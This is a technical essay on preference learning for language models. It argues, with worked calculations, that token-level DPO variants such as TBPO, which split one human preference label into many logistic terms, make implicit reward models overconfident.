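# Overconfidence in implicit reward models when one preference label is split into many likelihood terms

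## Preference labels, likelihoods and implicit rewards

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better as a preference label. A training program uses many of these labels to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a number, with higher numbers for the answers people tend to prefer. A small gap between two answers' numbers means a mild preference, and a large gap means nearly everyone prefers the same one. A reward model can therefore rank answers correctly and still overstate how strongly people prefer one to the other. One possible cause is that the training loss treats a single label as though it were many.

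*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. In the example, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other gave a 33-word answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change, and the person preferred it. This comparison is one observation because the person made one judgment, and the record doesn't show whether the name, the warning or the length decided it. The likelihood in the survey has one term per label. But a language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it is easy to write a loss that gives every token its own preference probability and its own copy of the label.

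### What multiplying terms assumes

A likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the recorded data, treated as a function of the model's parameters. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make this probability as large as possible. With several records, the likelihood is usually a product of one probability per record, and each probability is called a likelihood term. Programs minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each likelihood term contributes one summand to the loss.

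In general, the probability of records a and b together is the probability of a times the probability of b given a. Multiplying their separate probabilities is correct only if the records are independent given the parameters, meaning that a adds no information about b once the parameters are known.

Suppose a coin with unknown probability p of heads lands heads once, and ten reliable witnesses report it. The first report has probability p. Given the first, the other nine are certain, so each contributes a factor of 1 and the likelihood is p. Someone who treats the reports as independent writes p¹⁰ instead. (Had the witnesses been short-sighted, ten reports would indeed reveal more than one about how that toss fell. They would still carry no more than one toss's worth of information about the coin.)

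Counting the same toss ten times gives the data too much weight against a prior and makes the estimate look too precise, but it doesn't change the best-fitting value of p. If every value of p is equally plausible beforehand, the average estimate of p is 2/3 after one head, but 11/12 if that head is counted ten times. With no prior and 70 heads in 100 tosses, the best-fitting p is 0.70 whether each toss is counted once or ten times, because raising the whole likelihood to the tenth power does not move its peak. But the tenfold count reduces the standard error from 0.046 to 0.014, which is too small by a factor of √10. Tokens are not exact duplicates, since each has its own score, so the coin example doesn't show what happens to the peak when a loss copies one label onto many tokens.

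Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that analysts of paired comparisons often assume the outcomes are independent once the list of comparisons is fixed. This assumption concerns separate comparisons, so it does not justify dividing one comparison into parts.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the reward r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

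P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the preference probability, so comparisons can only determine differences between rewards.

Inverting the logistic function turns a win probability into a reward difference, which equals the log-odds. If 70% of people prefer A, the odds are 7 to 3 and the difference is log(7/3) = 0.847. A 90% win rate corresponds to 2.197 and a 99% win rate to 4.595.

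The margin is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one. The log loss for one label is −log σ(margin). Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives this line by line from the likelihood. If the predicted reward for A is 0.847 higher than for B, the loss is 0.357 when the label favours A and 1.204 when it favours B.

Each label records only the direction of a preference, but this loss can recover its strength because people disagree. Let a fraction q of people prefer A, and let d be the fitted reward difference. The average loss is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d), and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − q. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability, σ(d), equals q. If 70% of labels favor A, the other 30% keep d from rising above 0.847.

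A pair with only one label has no such disagreement, so its loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. In practice, margins stay finite because other pairs with conflicting labels share the same parameters, a penalty discourages large changes, or training stops early. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to train reward models for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

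### From reward to implicit reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, then train the language model to earn high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that training on a single loss can replace both stages. The method, DPO, follows from the RLHF objective in four steps.

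1. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability under the reference model. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses drawn from π.

2. For a fixed reward, the best π is π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from this very distribution, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

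3. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

4. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in the difference.

The implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The DPO loss is −log σ applied to the difference between the preferred response's implicit reward and the rejected one's. DPO needs no separate reward network because it computes the reward from the language model's own probabilities. Lambert judges that DPO and related methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the comparisons he reviews, but are still widely used because they are simple.

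A language model computes the probability of a response as a product over its tokens, so the logarithm turns the implicit reward into a sum:

implicit reward of y = Σ_t β log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. This product needs no independence assumption. Each token's probability is conditional on all the earlier tokens, which is exactly the "b given a" form that the careless treatment of the witnesses left out.

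Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived DPO in *From r to Q*, treating each token as a separate action, and obtained the same loss. It sums the token scores within each response, takes the difference between the two sums, and applies one logistic function to that difference. A loss of this form is a single-term loss, however many tokens it sums over. A split loss applies separate logistic functions to tokens, segments or pairs that all come from one label, and multiplies the results.

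The 2024 derivation is also a reason not to read much into a single token's score. At the optimum, that score equals the reward earned at the token plus the change in the value expected from the rest of the response. The label constrains only the difference between the two responses' total scores, so two models can distribute the same totals quite differently over the tokens and make the same prediction about the pair.

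### Beta and the margin

In the RLHF objective, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference, while a small one leaves it free to move and possibly to over-optimise. In the DPO loss, which has no separate penalty term, β "maps policy log ratios to implicit reward units", as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts it.

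When β is small, expressing even a modest preference can require a large change in the text probabilities. A 70% preference requires a margin of 0.847 whatever β is. With β = 0.5, the trained model must raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by a factor of (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, compared with the reference model. With β = 0.1, the same preference requires a factor of (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

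For each pair, the DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by β σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) is the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response being preferred. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model equals its reference and every margin is zero, and falls to 0.3 at a margin of 0.847 and 0.1 at 2.197. All tokens in both responses share this factor, so the weight on each token's gradient shrinks as the total margin grows, whereas in a split loss each term has its own factor.

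### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted preference probabilities match how often people prefer each response. For pairs, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) states that the predicted winner should win a fraction p of all comparisons to which the model gives probability p. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target human population and a particular distribution of comparisons, and a model that is calibrated on one distribution may be miscalibrated on another. The order of the responses also has to be independent of the label. If the preferred response always comes first, the first response wins every time, and there is no meaningful frequency to compare with the model's probabilities. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests fixing the order by hashing the responses,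 while *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for adding uncertainty estimates to reward models, counts every pair in both orders.

The table below uses invented figures to illustrate miscalibration in a model whose reward differences are all twice the correct size.

| People who prefer the response | Correct reward difference | Model's reward difference | Predicted probability | Gap in percentage points |
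|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.811 | 69.2% | 9.2 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 1.695 | 84.5% | 14.5 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 2.773 | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 4.394 | 98.8% | 8.8 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of pairs. With equal numbers of pairs in the four rows, the error is 0.117. Accuracy does not detect overconfidence, because doubling every difference leaves the predicted winners unchanged. A low calibration error does not show that a model is good either. If the order of the responses is random, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which response is preferred.

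*RewardUQ* gives an idea of the usual calibration error in real reward models. Its models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback and had calibration errors below 0.1 on the benchmark RewardBench. The losses it compares apply one logistic function per label, so these results are a baseline for single-term training and don't measure the effect of splitting a label into many terms.

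### Three things called overconfidence

The word "overconfident" covers at least three faults, and a model can have one without the others.

In the table, the model's preference prediction is too extreme, at 94% where 80% of people agree. The uncertainty interval around an estimated reward can also be too narrow, which is a separate problem. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 70 prefer A. The estimated reward difference is 0.847, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.28, which corresponds to win rates between 60% and 78%. Counting every label ten times shrinks the interval to 0.71–0.98, or 67% to 73%. The prediction is still 70% and still calibrated, but the interval overstates its precision. *RewardUQ* measures the two problems separately, with one calibration error for the predictions and another for the bounds, but calls both overconfidence. It finds smaller models slightly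 overconfident in their predicted probabilities, and it cites the "higher overconfidence" of larger models as the reason for weak gains on a score that penalises wrong rankings with non-overlapping reward intervals.

Researchers also often call a language model overconfident when its distribution has low entropy, meaning it puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations, and its most probable answer is wrong too often. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors between 14.22% and 20.10% on multiple-choice questions in preference-trained models. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares several ways of training one 4-billion-parameter model. DPO made the model's answer probabilities less reliable, whereas supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. The paper notes that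 DPO fits the probability that one response beats another, not the probability of producing a response.

Xiao and colleagues describe a "preference collapse", in which the preferred response's share of the two responses' combined probability exceeds the proportion of people who prefer it. For example, if the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses, 70% of people prefer one of them, and β = 0.1, the exact DPO solution makes the preferred response 4,800 times as likely as the other. That response then has 99.98% of the combined probability, while the implicit reward model still predicts a calibrated 70%. A small β can thus concentrate probability on one response even when no label is counted twice. Measurements of answer probabilities in DPO models therefore cannot show, by themselves, that the implicit reward is overconfident, let alone that splitting a label caused the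 overconfidence.

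## Which token-level losses split a label and which do not

Since 2024, several research groups have published DPO variants that they call token-level. Most are still single-term losses that weight or adjust the token scores before summing them, but a few are split losses. The formula alone is enough to tell them apart, because the logistic function σ is outside the sum over tokens in a single-term loss and inside it in a split loss.

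### One logistic function or several

Take a pair of responses with three tokens each. Let a_t be the token score β log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response's token at position t, let b_t be the score of the rejected response's token at the same position, and let d_t = a_t − b_t. The single-term loss, which is DPO's, is

−log σ(d₁ + d₂ + d₃).

The split loss is

−log σ(d₁) − log σ(d₂) − log σ(d₃).

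Suppose the three differences are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.347. They add up to 0.847, so the label has a probability of 0.70 under the single-term loss, which equals 0.357. The split loss uses a separate probability for each difference (0.731, 0.378 and 0.586) and equals 0.313 + 0.974 + 0.535 = 1.822.

The gradients differ too. In DPO every token gets the same multiplier, a property that *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the "isotropic scaling assumption". In this example the shared multiplier, σ(−margin), is 0.30. In the split loss the multipliers are 0.27, 0.62 and 0.41, so the second token gets the largest one even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. At the start of training every multiplier is 0.5 in both losses, so the first gradient step is identical and the gradients differ only once the token scores have changed.

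A loss that splits the label also needs a rule for pairing tokens across the two responses. DPO can subtract a sum of 40 token scores from a sum of 300, but for a token-by-token comparison, the rule must also cover the 260 tokens left over.

*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) connects the two forms. Its loss cuts each response into pieces, sums the token scores within each piece, applies a log-sigmoid to the difference between the two responses' sums for each piece, and adds the results without dividing by the number of pieces. One-token pieces give the split loss above, two-token pieces would give two terms for the three-token pair, and a single piece covering the whole response gives DPO.

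### Methods that keep one logistic function

The method with the most misleading name for this purpose is TDPO, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from a reward for each token. Their central quantity is the advantage of a token: how much better it is, in expected total reward, than what the reference model would write on average at that point. They show that the Bradley-Terry probability for two whole responses equals σ of one response's summed advantages minus the other's. At the optimum each advantage is the token score plus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference's and the trained model's next-token distributions. The preference probability is therefore

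σ( Σ_t [a_t + β KL_t(preferred)] − Σ_t [b_t + β KL_t(rejected)] ).

The divergences appear because the normalising constant Z, which cancels in DPO, now depends on the text written so far and differs between the two responses. "Token-level" refers to the advantages and the divergences, but the loss still has one σ and one likelihood term per label.

In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) note that a preferred response can contain poor tokens, so they multiply each token's score and divergence by an importance weight and put the weighted sums inside a single σ. To estimate the weights, they compare two models, one that favours good tokens and one that favours bad ones. They get these models by prompting, by supervised training on the preferred and rejected responses separately, or by running DPO once with the recorded labels and once with the labels reversed. They then take the log-ratio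 of the two models' probabilities for each token, clamp it to a fixed range and exponentiate it to get the weight. They describe the result as TDPO with an importance weight on each token.

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes β from token to token. It takes a token reward r̂ from a previously trained DPO model, then multiplies β by 1 + αr̂ in the preferred response and by 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one. Setting these multipliers to 1 recovers DPO. The derivation leaves an extra offset inside σ, made of normalising constants. The method drops this offset on the grounds that σ is increasing, so the offset can't change which of two policies gives a pair the higher probability.

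That argument holds for the ranking but not for the probability. If 70% of people prefer a response, the loss with the offset is lowest when the margin plus the offset equals 0.847, and the loss without it is lowest when the margin alone equals 0.847. The fitted margin then no longer equals the reward difference in the derivation, even though the loss counts each label once.

More recent methods mostly differ in where the token weights come from. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the reference model which response is better and record how much its one-token verdict attends to each token of the two responses. Their method, AttentionPO, scales these weights to sum to the response length, as DPO's weights of 1 do. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) reweight only the rejected response, because a wrong answer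 often contains correct arithmetic or good formatting that the model should keep. They reduce the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as the preferred response's. Their formula keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token loses at least a quarter of its DPO weight, while preferred tokens keep their weight of 1.

*2D-DPO* (2024) uses additional quality scores for separate segments. It multiplies the token log-ratios by these scores, sums over all segments and applies σ once, so a loss can use finer supervision without splitting the label. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) matches tokens by position, padding the shorter response, to limit the damage from wrong labels. It also sums the weighted differences d_t before applying the outer function, so matching tokens doesn't by itself split the label.

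Length normalisation fits into the same form. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) rewrites two losses as token weights inside one log-sigmoid. SimPO, which has no reference model, weights every token by one over the response's length. LD-DPO gives tokens full weight up to the length of the shorter response and a weight of α after that. Both change how the margin grows with length without changing how many times a label counts.

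### Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately split the label in *TokenRatio*. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The method begins with a preference model for single steps. At step t, the two responses have different prefixes, where a prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the preferred response's next token beats the rejected one's with probability σ(S − S′), where S and S′ are the two tokens' scores given their respective prefixes. In TBPO-Q, the score is the Q-value, which is the expected total reward if the model writes this token and the reference model writes the rest. In TBPO-A, the score is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the prefix's value.

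Their equation 11 then gives the probability that the first t tokens of one response beat the first t tokens of the other as the product of the t step probabilities.

The factors in equation 11 are conditional on the earlier tokens but not on the outcomes of the earlier comparisons, so multiplying them does not apply the chain rule to those outcomes, although it resembles the chain rule for token probabilities. When one label decides all the outcomes, a response that wins step 1 is certain to win steps 2 and 3, so those steps should each contribute a factor of 1, like the nine extra witnesses to the coin toss.

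In the three-token example, three separate comparisons have eight possible outcomes. The preferred response wins all three with probability 0.731 × 0.378 × 0.586 = 0.162 and loses all three with probability 0.069. The remaining 0.769 is the probability of mixed outcomes, such as a win, a loss and a win, which a single label cannot record. The product does not exclude these outcomes. Excluding them raises the probability of the label to 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.069) = 0.70, exactly the DPO value.

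The same holds for any number of tokens. Since σ(−d)/σ(d) = e^(−d), the probability of losing every step divided by the probability of winning every step is e^(−Σd_t), and it follows that

Π σ(d_t) / [Π σ(d_t) + Π σ(−d_t)] = σ(Σ d_t).

So the token-level model becomes the single-term model once we account for a single label covering every step. TBPO trains on the separate steps without this correction.

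#### The state weight

TBPO compares tokens that follow different prefixes, so the constant Z does not cancel, just as in TDPO. The state weight w_t makes up for this. In TBPO-Q,

w_t = Z(rejected prefix) / Z(preferred prefix),

and the difference that enters σ becomes d_t = a_t − b_t − β log w_t. If the preferred prefix is already the more promising one, w_t is below 1 and the last term adds to d_t, so the next token has less of the preference left to explain. At the first step both prefixes are just the prompt, and w_1 is 1. Despite its name, w_t acts in this formula as an offset to the margin. It does not reduce the weight of the label or the number of terms.

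Computing Z exactly is impractical, so TBPO-Q trains a small extra network on the language model's last hidden layer to predict log Z, and blocks that network's gradients from reaching the language model. TBPO-A does not need Z, because its w_t depends on the difference between the divergences at the two prefixes. TBPO-A estimates each divergence from one token as r − 1 − log r, where r is the trained model's probability for the token divided by the reference model's.

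With the exact divergences, d_t in TBPO-A is the difference between two of TDPO's advantages, so the two methods score tokens by the same formula. TDPO sums the scores and applies σ once, while TBPO-A applies σ at every step.

#### The average, the cut and the loss

Nguyen and colleagues average the step losses over T steps, where T is the length of the shorter response. Averaging keeps long responses from counting more than short ones, but the loss still contains T separate comparisons, and it ignores all tokens after position T. In the South African example, TBPO would train on only as many tokens of the preferred answer as the two-word rejected answer has, and ignore roughly thirty words. LD-DPO with α = 0 would ignore the same tokens, but it would make one comparison inside a single logistic function.

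The "Bregman" in the name refers to a family of ways to measure the distance between two ratios. TBPO fits the model's ratio R = e^(−d_t) to the ratio of the probability of losing a step to the probability of winning it. For a chosen convex function h, the loss at each step is

h′(R)·R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

One choice of h yields −log σ(d_t), up to a constant factor. The published TBPO experiments use a different h by default, and with the stated settings, λ = 0 and s = 4, the step loss is (e^(−d_t) − d_t − 1)/4. If labels conflict, this loss has the same best-fitting d_t as the logistic loss, the log-odds. But its downward slope is (1 + e^(−d_t))/4, which never falls below 0.25. At d_t = 2.197, a 90% preference, the slope is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the logistic loss. With only one label on a pair, the default TBPO loss therefore keeps widening the gap between the token scores at a nearly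 constant rate, while the slope of the logistic loss shrinks towards zero. TBPO's preference model has T logistic functions, but its default training minimises a different loss.

The label enters only in the last line of the proof that makes the loss trainable. Before that line, the average is over preferences between prefixes, which nobody has recorded. The last line replaces it with an average over the recorded preferences between whole responses, without a separate argument for doing so.

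### The case for preferences at every token

Language models write one token at a time, but DPO treats a response as a single unit. Nguyen and colleagues consider this DPO's main defect because it leaves credit assignment (working out which tokens account for the preference) to happen indirectly. An early mistake can spoil the rest of a response even as the total margin improves. In one of their test questions, three-quarters of the students in a grade have a desktop computer, 20 do not, and the model must find the total number of students. A baseline model starts by subtracting 20 from 75 and never reaches the right answer, while the TBPO model sets a quarter of x equal to 20 and gets 80.

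They want a model that makes the preferred choice at every prefix. TDPO and TIS-DPO do not enforce this, they argue, because both methods spread a whole-response preference over the tokens. They prove that minimising their divergence recovers the best policy for the token-level objective if their token-level preference model holds and the language model is flexible enough. They also expect that training on ever longer prefixes will encourage good early partial answers for later text to build on, making responses shorter and more precise.

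*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on whole responses may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones, which is a problem for anyone who needs to score unfinished text. The paper's remedy is a split loss outside DPO: it trains the reward model on partial responses, each of which inherits the label of the whole. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the predicted preference between two prefixes then converges to the frequency with which responses that begin with one beat responses that begin with the other. That frequency is sensible to estimate, so a single term of a split loss can be a good model, but multiplying the terms treats each as new evidence when they all share one label.

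Nguyen and colleagues anticipate the objection that TBPO repeats one label at every token. They reply that labels are "not merely copied to every timestep as hard tokenwise win/loss annotations" but give rise to a sequence of local comparisons, each conditional on its prefixes. They concede that a naive decomposition could favour tokens that look plausible locally but harm the response as a whole. To guard against this, they say, TBPO compares growing prefixes rather than isolated tokens, and w_t stops the loss from attributing the entire preference to one step. They present TBPO as a surrogate for whole-response preferences and do not assume that improving local decisions is always enough.

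The reply describes the scores fairly, but it doesn't create any new judgments. Zhu and colleagues introduce PORT with a pair whose preferred response begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was" and whose rejected response begins "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it". Over the first five words the prefixes and tokens are the same, so every d_t is zero and the model learns nothing from these steps, as one would hope. Next, "Canberra" is compared with "Sydney", which is presumably the difference the label is about. After the commas, "which" is compared with "as", then "was" with "it". Each of these comparisons has its own logistic function, and all of them use the same preference label.

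TBPO-Q's comparison at this step can be read as one between "Canberra, which" and "Sydney, as". The first is the better beginning, but for the same reason as one step earlier, so the loss counts the same evidence again. TBPO-A uses an advantage, which excludes the value of the prefix, so it compares only "which" with "as". The label provides almost no evidence about that comparison, yet the loss gives this step the same weight as the one that decided the preference.

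Scoring prefixes does not require splitting the label either. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to complete pairs and alternates it with a second loss, which ties a partial response's score to that of its best possible completion. The label then counts once, and the prefix scores follow from a constraint on the reward model. Anyone who wants meaningful prefix scores has good reason not to rely on whole-response training alone, but much less reason to copy the label.

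### Splits by segment

A loss can also split a label into a few larger parts. *HiPO* (Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers to mathematical questions from Stack Exchange. GPT-4.1 rewrites each answer as three segments: a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the final answer. HiPO computes a DPO loss for each segment and one for the whole response, then takes a weighted sum of the four.

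All four terms reuse one label, and every token counts twice, once in its segment and once in the whole answer. Kachroo and colleagues explicitly assume that each segment of the preferred answer will be preferred to its counterpart, as long as the recasting does not distort the answers much. But the label compares complete answers, and an answer can be preferred for its final result even if it restates the question more clumsily.

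HiPO limits the combined weight of its loss terms, which totals 1.00 in two of the three stages of its stepwise training and 1.05 in the other. In the first stage, the restatement has a weight of 0.60, the reasoning and the answer 0.15 each, and the whole response 0.10. Kachroo and colleagues also train models with a single nonzero weight, so each label has one logistic term, attached to one segment.

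CHiP, a method for models that describe images, has a more mixed loss. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, add up four parts, and only two of them are likelihood terms for the recorded label:

- The response term is ordinary DPO on the preferred and rejected descriptions.
- The segment term applies a second log-sigmoid to the same two descriptions, with extra weight on the passages that differ between them. It reuses the label.
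- The token term is a difference between two sums of divergences, as in TDPO. The label determines which response is which, but there is no logistic function and no preference probability.
- The visual term does have a logistic function. It compares the probability of the preferred description given the real image with its probability given a noisy copy. No person made this comparison. Fu and colleagues construct it by adding the noise.

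The count of two overstates how much CHiP repeats the label. The segment term divides its score by a weighted length. For a description of 100 tokens, its initial pull on an unchanged token is therefore about one hundredth of the response term's, or three hundredths in the experiments that give the segment term a weight of 3. The segments also add some information beyond the label, because the training data pair descriptions from before and after hallucinated details were corrected, and the differences indicate where the errors were. CHiP could have used that information to set token weights inside a single logistic function, as *2D-DPO* does with its segment scores.

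The table counts only logistic terms that reuse the recorded label. T is the length of the shorter response.

| Method | Logistic terms per label | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | None; every token has weight 1 |
| TDPO | 1 | None; adds a divergence at every token |
| TIS-DPO | 1 | None; importance weights from a clamped log-ratio |
| TGDPO | 1 | None; weights of 1 ± α times a token reward |
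| 2D-DPO | 1 | Segment scores act as token weights |
| AttentionPO | 1 | Weights total the response length |
| PORT | 1 | Token weights; pads the shorter response |
| GAW-PO | 1 | Rejected tokens weighted 0.27 to 0.73, preferred tokens 1 |
| SimPO | 1 | Divides by each response's own length |
| LD-DPO | 1 | Weight α beyond position T |
| Autoregressive DPO | One per piece | None; sums over pieces |
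| TBPO | T | Averages over T steps; drops tokens beyond T |
| HiPO | 4, or 1 in single-segment runs | Fixed weights totalling 1.00 or 1.05 in stepwise training |
| CHiP | 2 | Response term unnormalised; segment score divided by weighted length |

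## What exact calculation shows about learned preference strength

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and both responses have ten tokens. A single-term loss fits one margin, 0.847, and predicts 70%. A split loss fits ten token margins, and their sum is the implicit reward difference between the responses. We can calculate how strong a preference that sum expresses if we assume that each token margin can take any value independently, no prior or penalty constrains the margins, and training continues until the loss stops falling. Real training satisfies none of these assumptions exactly, so the results are properties of the loss, not measurements of a trained model.

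### Ten outcomes that always agree

All ten outcomes copy one label, so by the chain rule the first contributes a factor of 0.7 and the other nine each contribute a factor of 1.

A split loss with ten margins of 0.847 instead uses 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. Ten independent outcomes would all agree only 2.8% of the time, but in the training data they always agree.

The ten outcomes remain dependent even after conditioning on the text of both responses. People who read the same two responses still disagree about which is better, so the text does not determine the winner. Once the first outcome is known, however, the other nine are too. Multiplying the ten probabilities is therefore correct only when everyone prefers the same response, which makes every factor equal to 1.

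### Why the total margin grows with the number of terms

If 70% of the labels favour A, the average split loss is

Σ_t [−0.7 log σ(d_t) − 0.3 log σ(−d_t)].

Each d_t appears in only one term of the sum, so its optimal value is 0.847, the same as for a single margin. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the only value that minimises the expected logistic loss when the predictor is unrestricted. It is also the best value under TBPO's default loss.

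Each comparison is calibrated by itself, but the ten margins add up to 8.47, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.98%. Adding log-odds multiplies odds, so odds of 7 to 3 become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. In the repeated coin toss, all ten reports shared one parameter, so its best-fitting value did not change. Here the label is used to fit ten parameters, and the prediction adds them together.

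The table shows the preference that the summed margin predicts.

| People who prefer A | 1 term | 2 terms | 5 terms | 10 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 73.2% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

If two pairs have the same 70% preference but one is split into 10 comparisons and the other into 100, their total margins would be 8.47 and 84.7, so the reward difference partly measures length.

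Nguyen and colleagues also multiply odds in their proof of TBPO's optimality. They treat the product of the odds from all T steps as the odds that one whole response beats the other. With ten steps at 7 to 3, that product is about 4,800 to 1, although the labelers split 7 to 3.

### Prefixes that predict the label less well

Ten margins of 0.847 are an extreme case, because they require the first token to predict the label as well as the complete response does. Many responses begin alike and diverge later. If the data contain many pairs with the same beginnings, the best-fitting margin at step t is the log-odds that A wins given only the two prefixes up to that point.

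Suppose this win probability rises evenly from 50% at the first prefix to 70% at the tenth. The log-odds then rise from 0 to 0.847 and sum to 4.13, which gives a predicted preference of 98.4%. The excess over the correct margin falls from 7.63 to 3.28, but the prediction is still far above the correct 70%.

The mistake is like adding up ten daily bank balances to find the final balance, instead of adding up the daily changes. The log-odds here change by 0.09 to 0.10 at each step, and the nine changes add up to 0.847.

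Each DPO token score includes the change in expected value that its token brings. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, adding the scores cancels the intermediate values and leaves the response's total reward minus the value of the prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the prompt's value too.

Prefix scores fitted to copied labels can still be useful if they are not added together. In the example, the fifth prefix has log-odds of 0.359, which on its own gives a calibrated probability of 58.9%. *TreeBoN* (2024), a method for searching among partial responses during generation, also gives each prefix one score, which it computes by adding a DPO model's token scores up to that point. This sum is valid because each DPO token score is the change from the previous prefix to the next. Adding the log-odds of successive prefixes would count the early evidence again at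 every step.

### Dividing the loss by the number of terms

TBPO averages its T step losses, but this does not reduce the total margin it learns, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not move its minimum. With T = 10, each token margin still settles at 0.847, and the total is still 8.47.

Averaging changes how much weight a label has relative to a prior. Suppose a developer starts with a standard normal prior on a single margin m, and one person prefers A. The most probable margin maximises log σ(m) − m²/2, so it satisfies σ(−m) = m. The solution is m = 0.40, which gives a 60% predicted probability of preferring A.

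If a program counts that judgment 100 times, the equation becomes 100σ(−m) = m. The margin rises to 3.36 and the prediction to 97%, as though 100 people had independently agreed. Dividing the loss by 100 restores the margin to exactly 0.40. If TBPO's default step loss replaced the logistic loss, 100 copies would raise the margin to 25, because the slope of the step loss never falls below a quarter. Averaging would reduce the margin to 0.42.

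This cure works completely only when the repeated terms all contain the same margin. Token margins are different. Take ten of them, put the standard normal prior on their total, and let 70% of the labels favour A. By symmetry the ten margins are equal, so for n labels the summed split loss leads to n(0.7 − σ(m/10)) = m. Averaging replaces n by n/10, while the single-term equation is n(0.7 − σ(m)) = m. The solutions give these predictions:

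| Labels on the pair | Single-term loss | Split loss, summed | Split loss, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.2% | 83.2% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 69.2% | 99.7% | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 69.9% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Averaging makes the prediction too weak with ten labels but too strong with a hundred, and the error grows with more labels. The averaged loss needs ten times as many labels as the summed loss to reach the same error, but the predictions from both approach 99.98%, while the prediction from the single-term loss approaches 70%. Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, so the repeated labels here represent many similar pairs that share parameters.

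### TBPO-A and its divergences

TBPO's state weights, which adjust each token margin for the difference between the two prefixes, could in principle absorb the excess.

In TBPO-A, each token margin is the difference between two advantages, so ten margins of 0.847 add up to 8.47. TDPO (Zeng et al.) puts the sum of the margins inside a single logistic function, where that sum should be 0.847.

The implicit reward difference leaves out the divergences that the advantages include, so it equals

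8.47 + β × (total divergence on the rejected response − total divergence on the preferred one).

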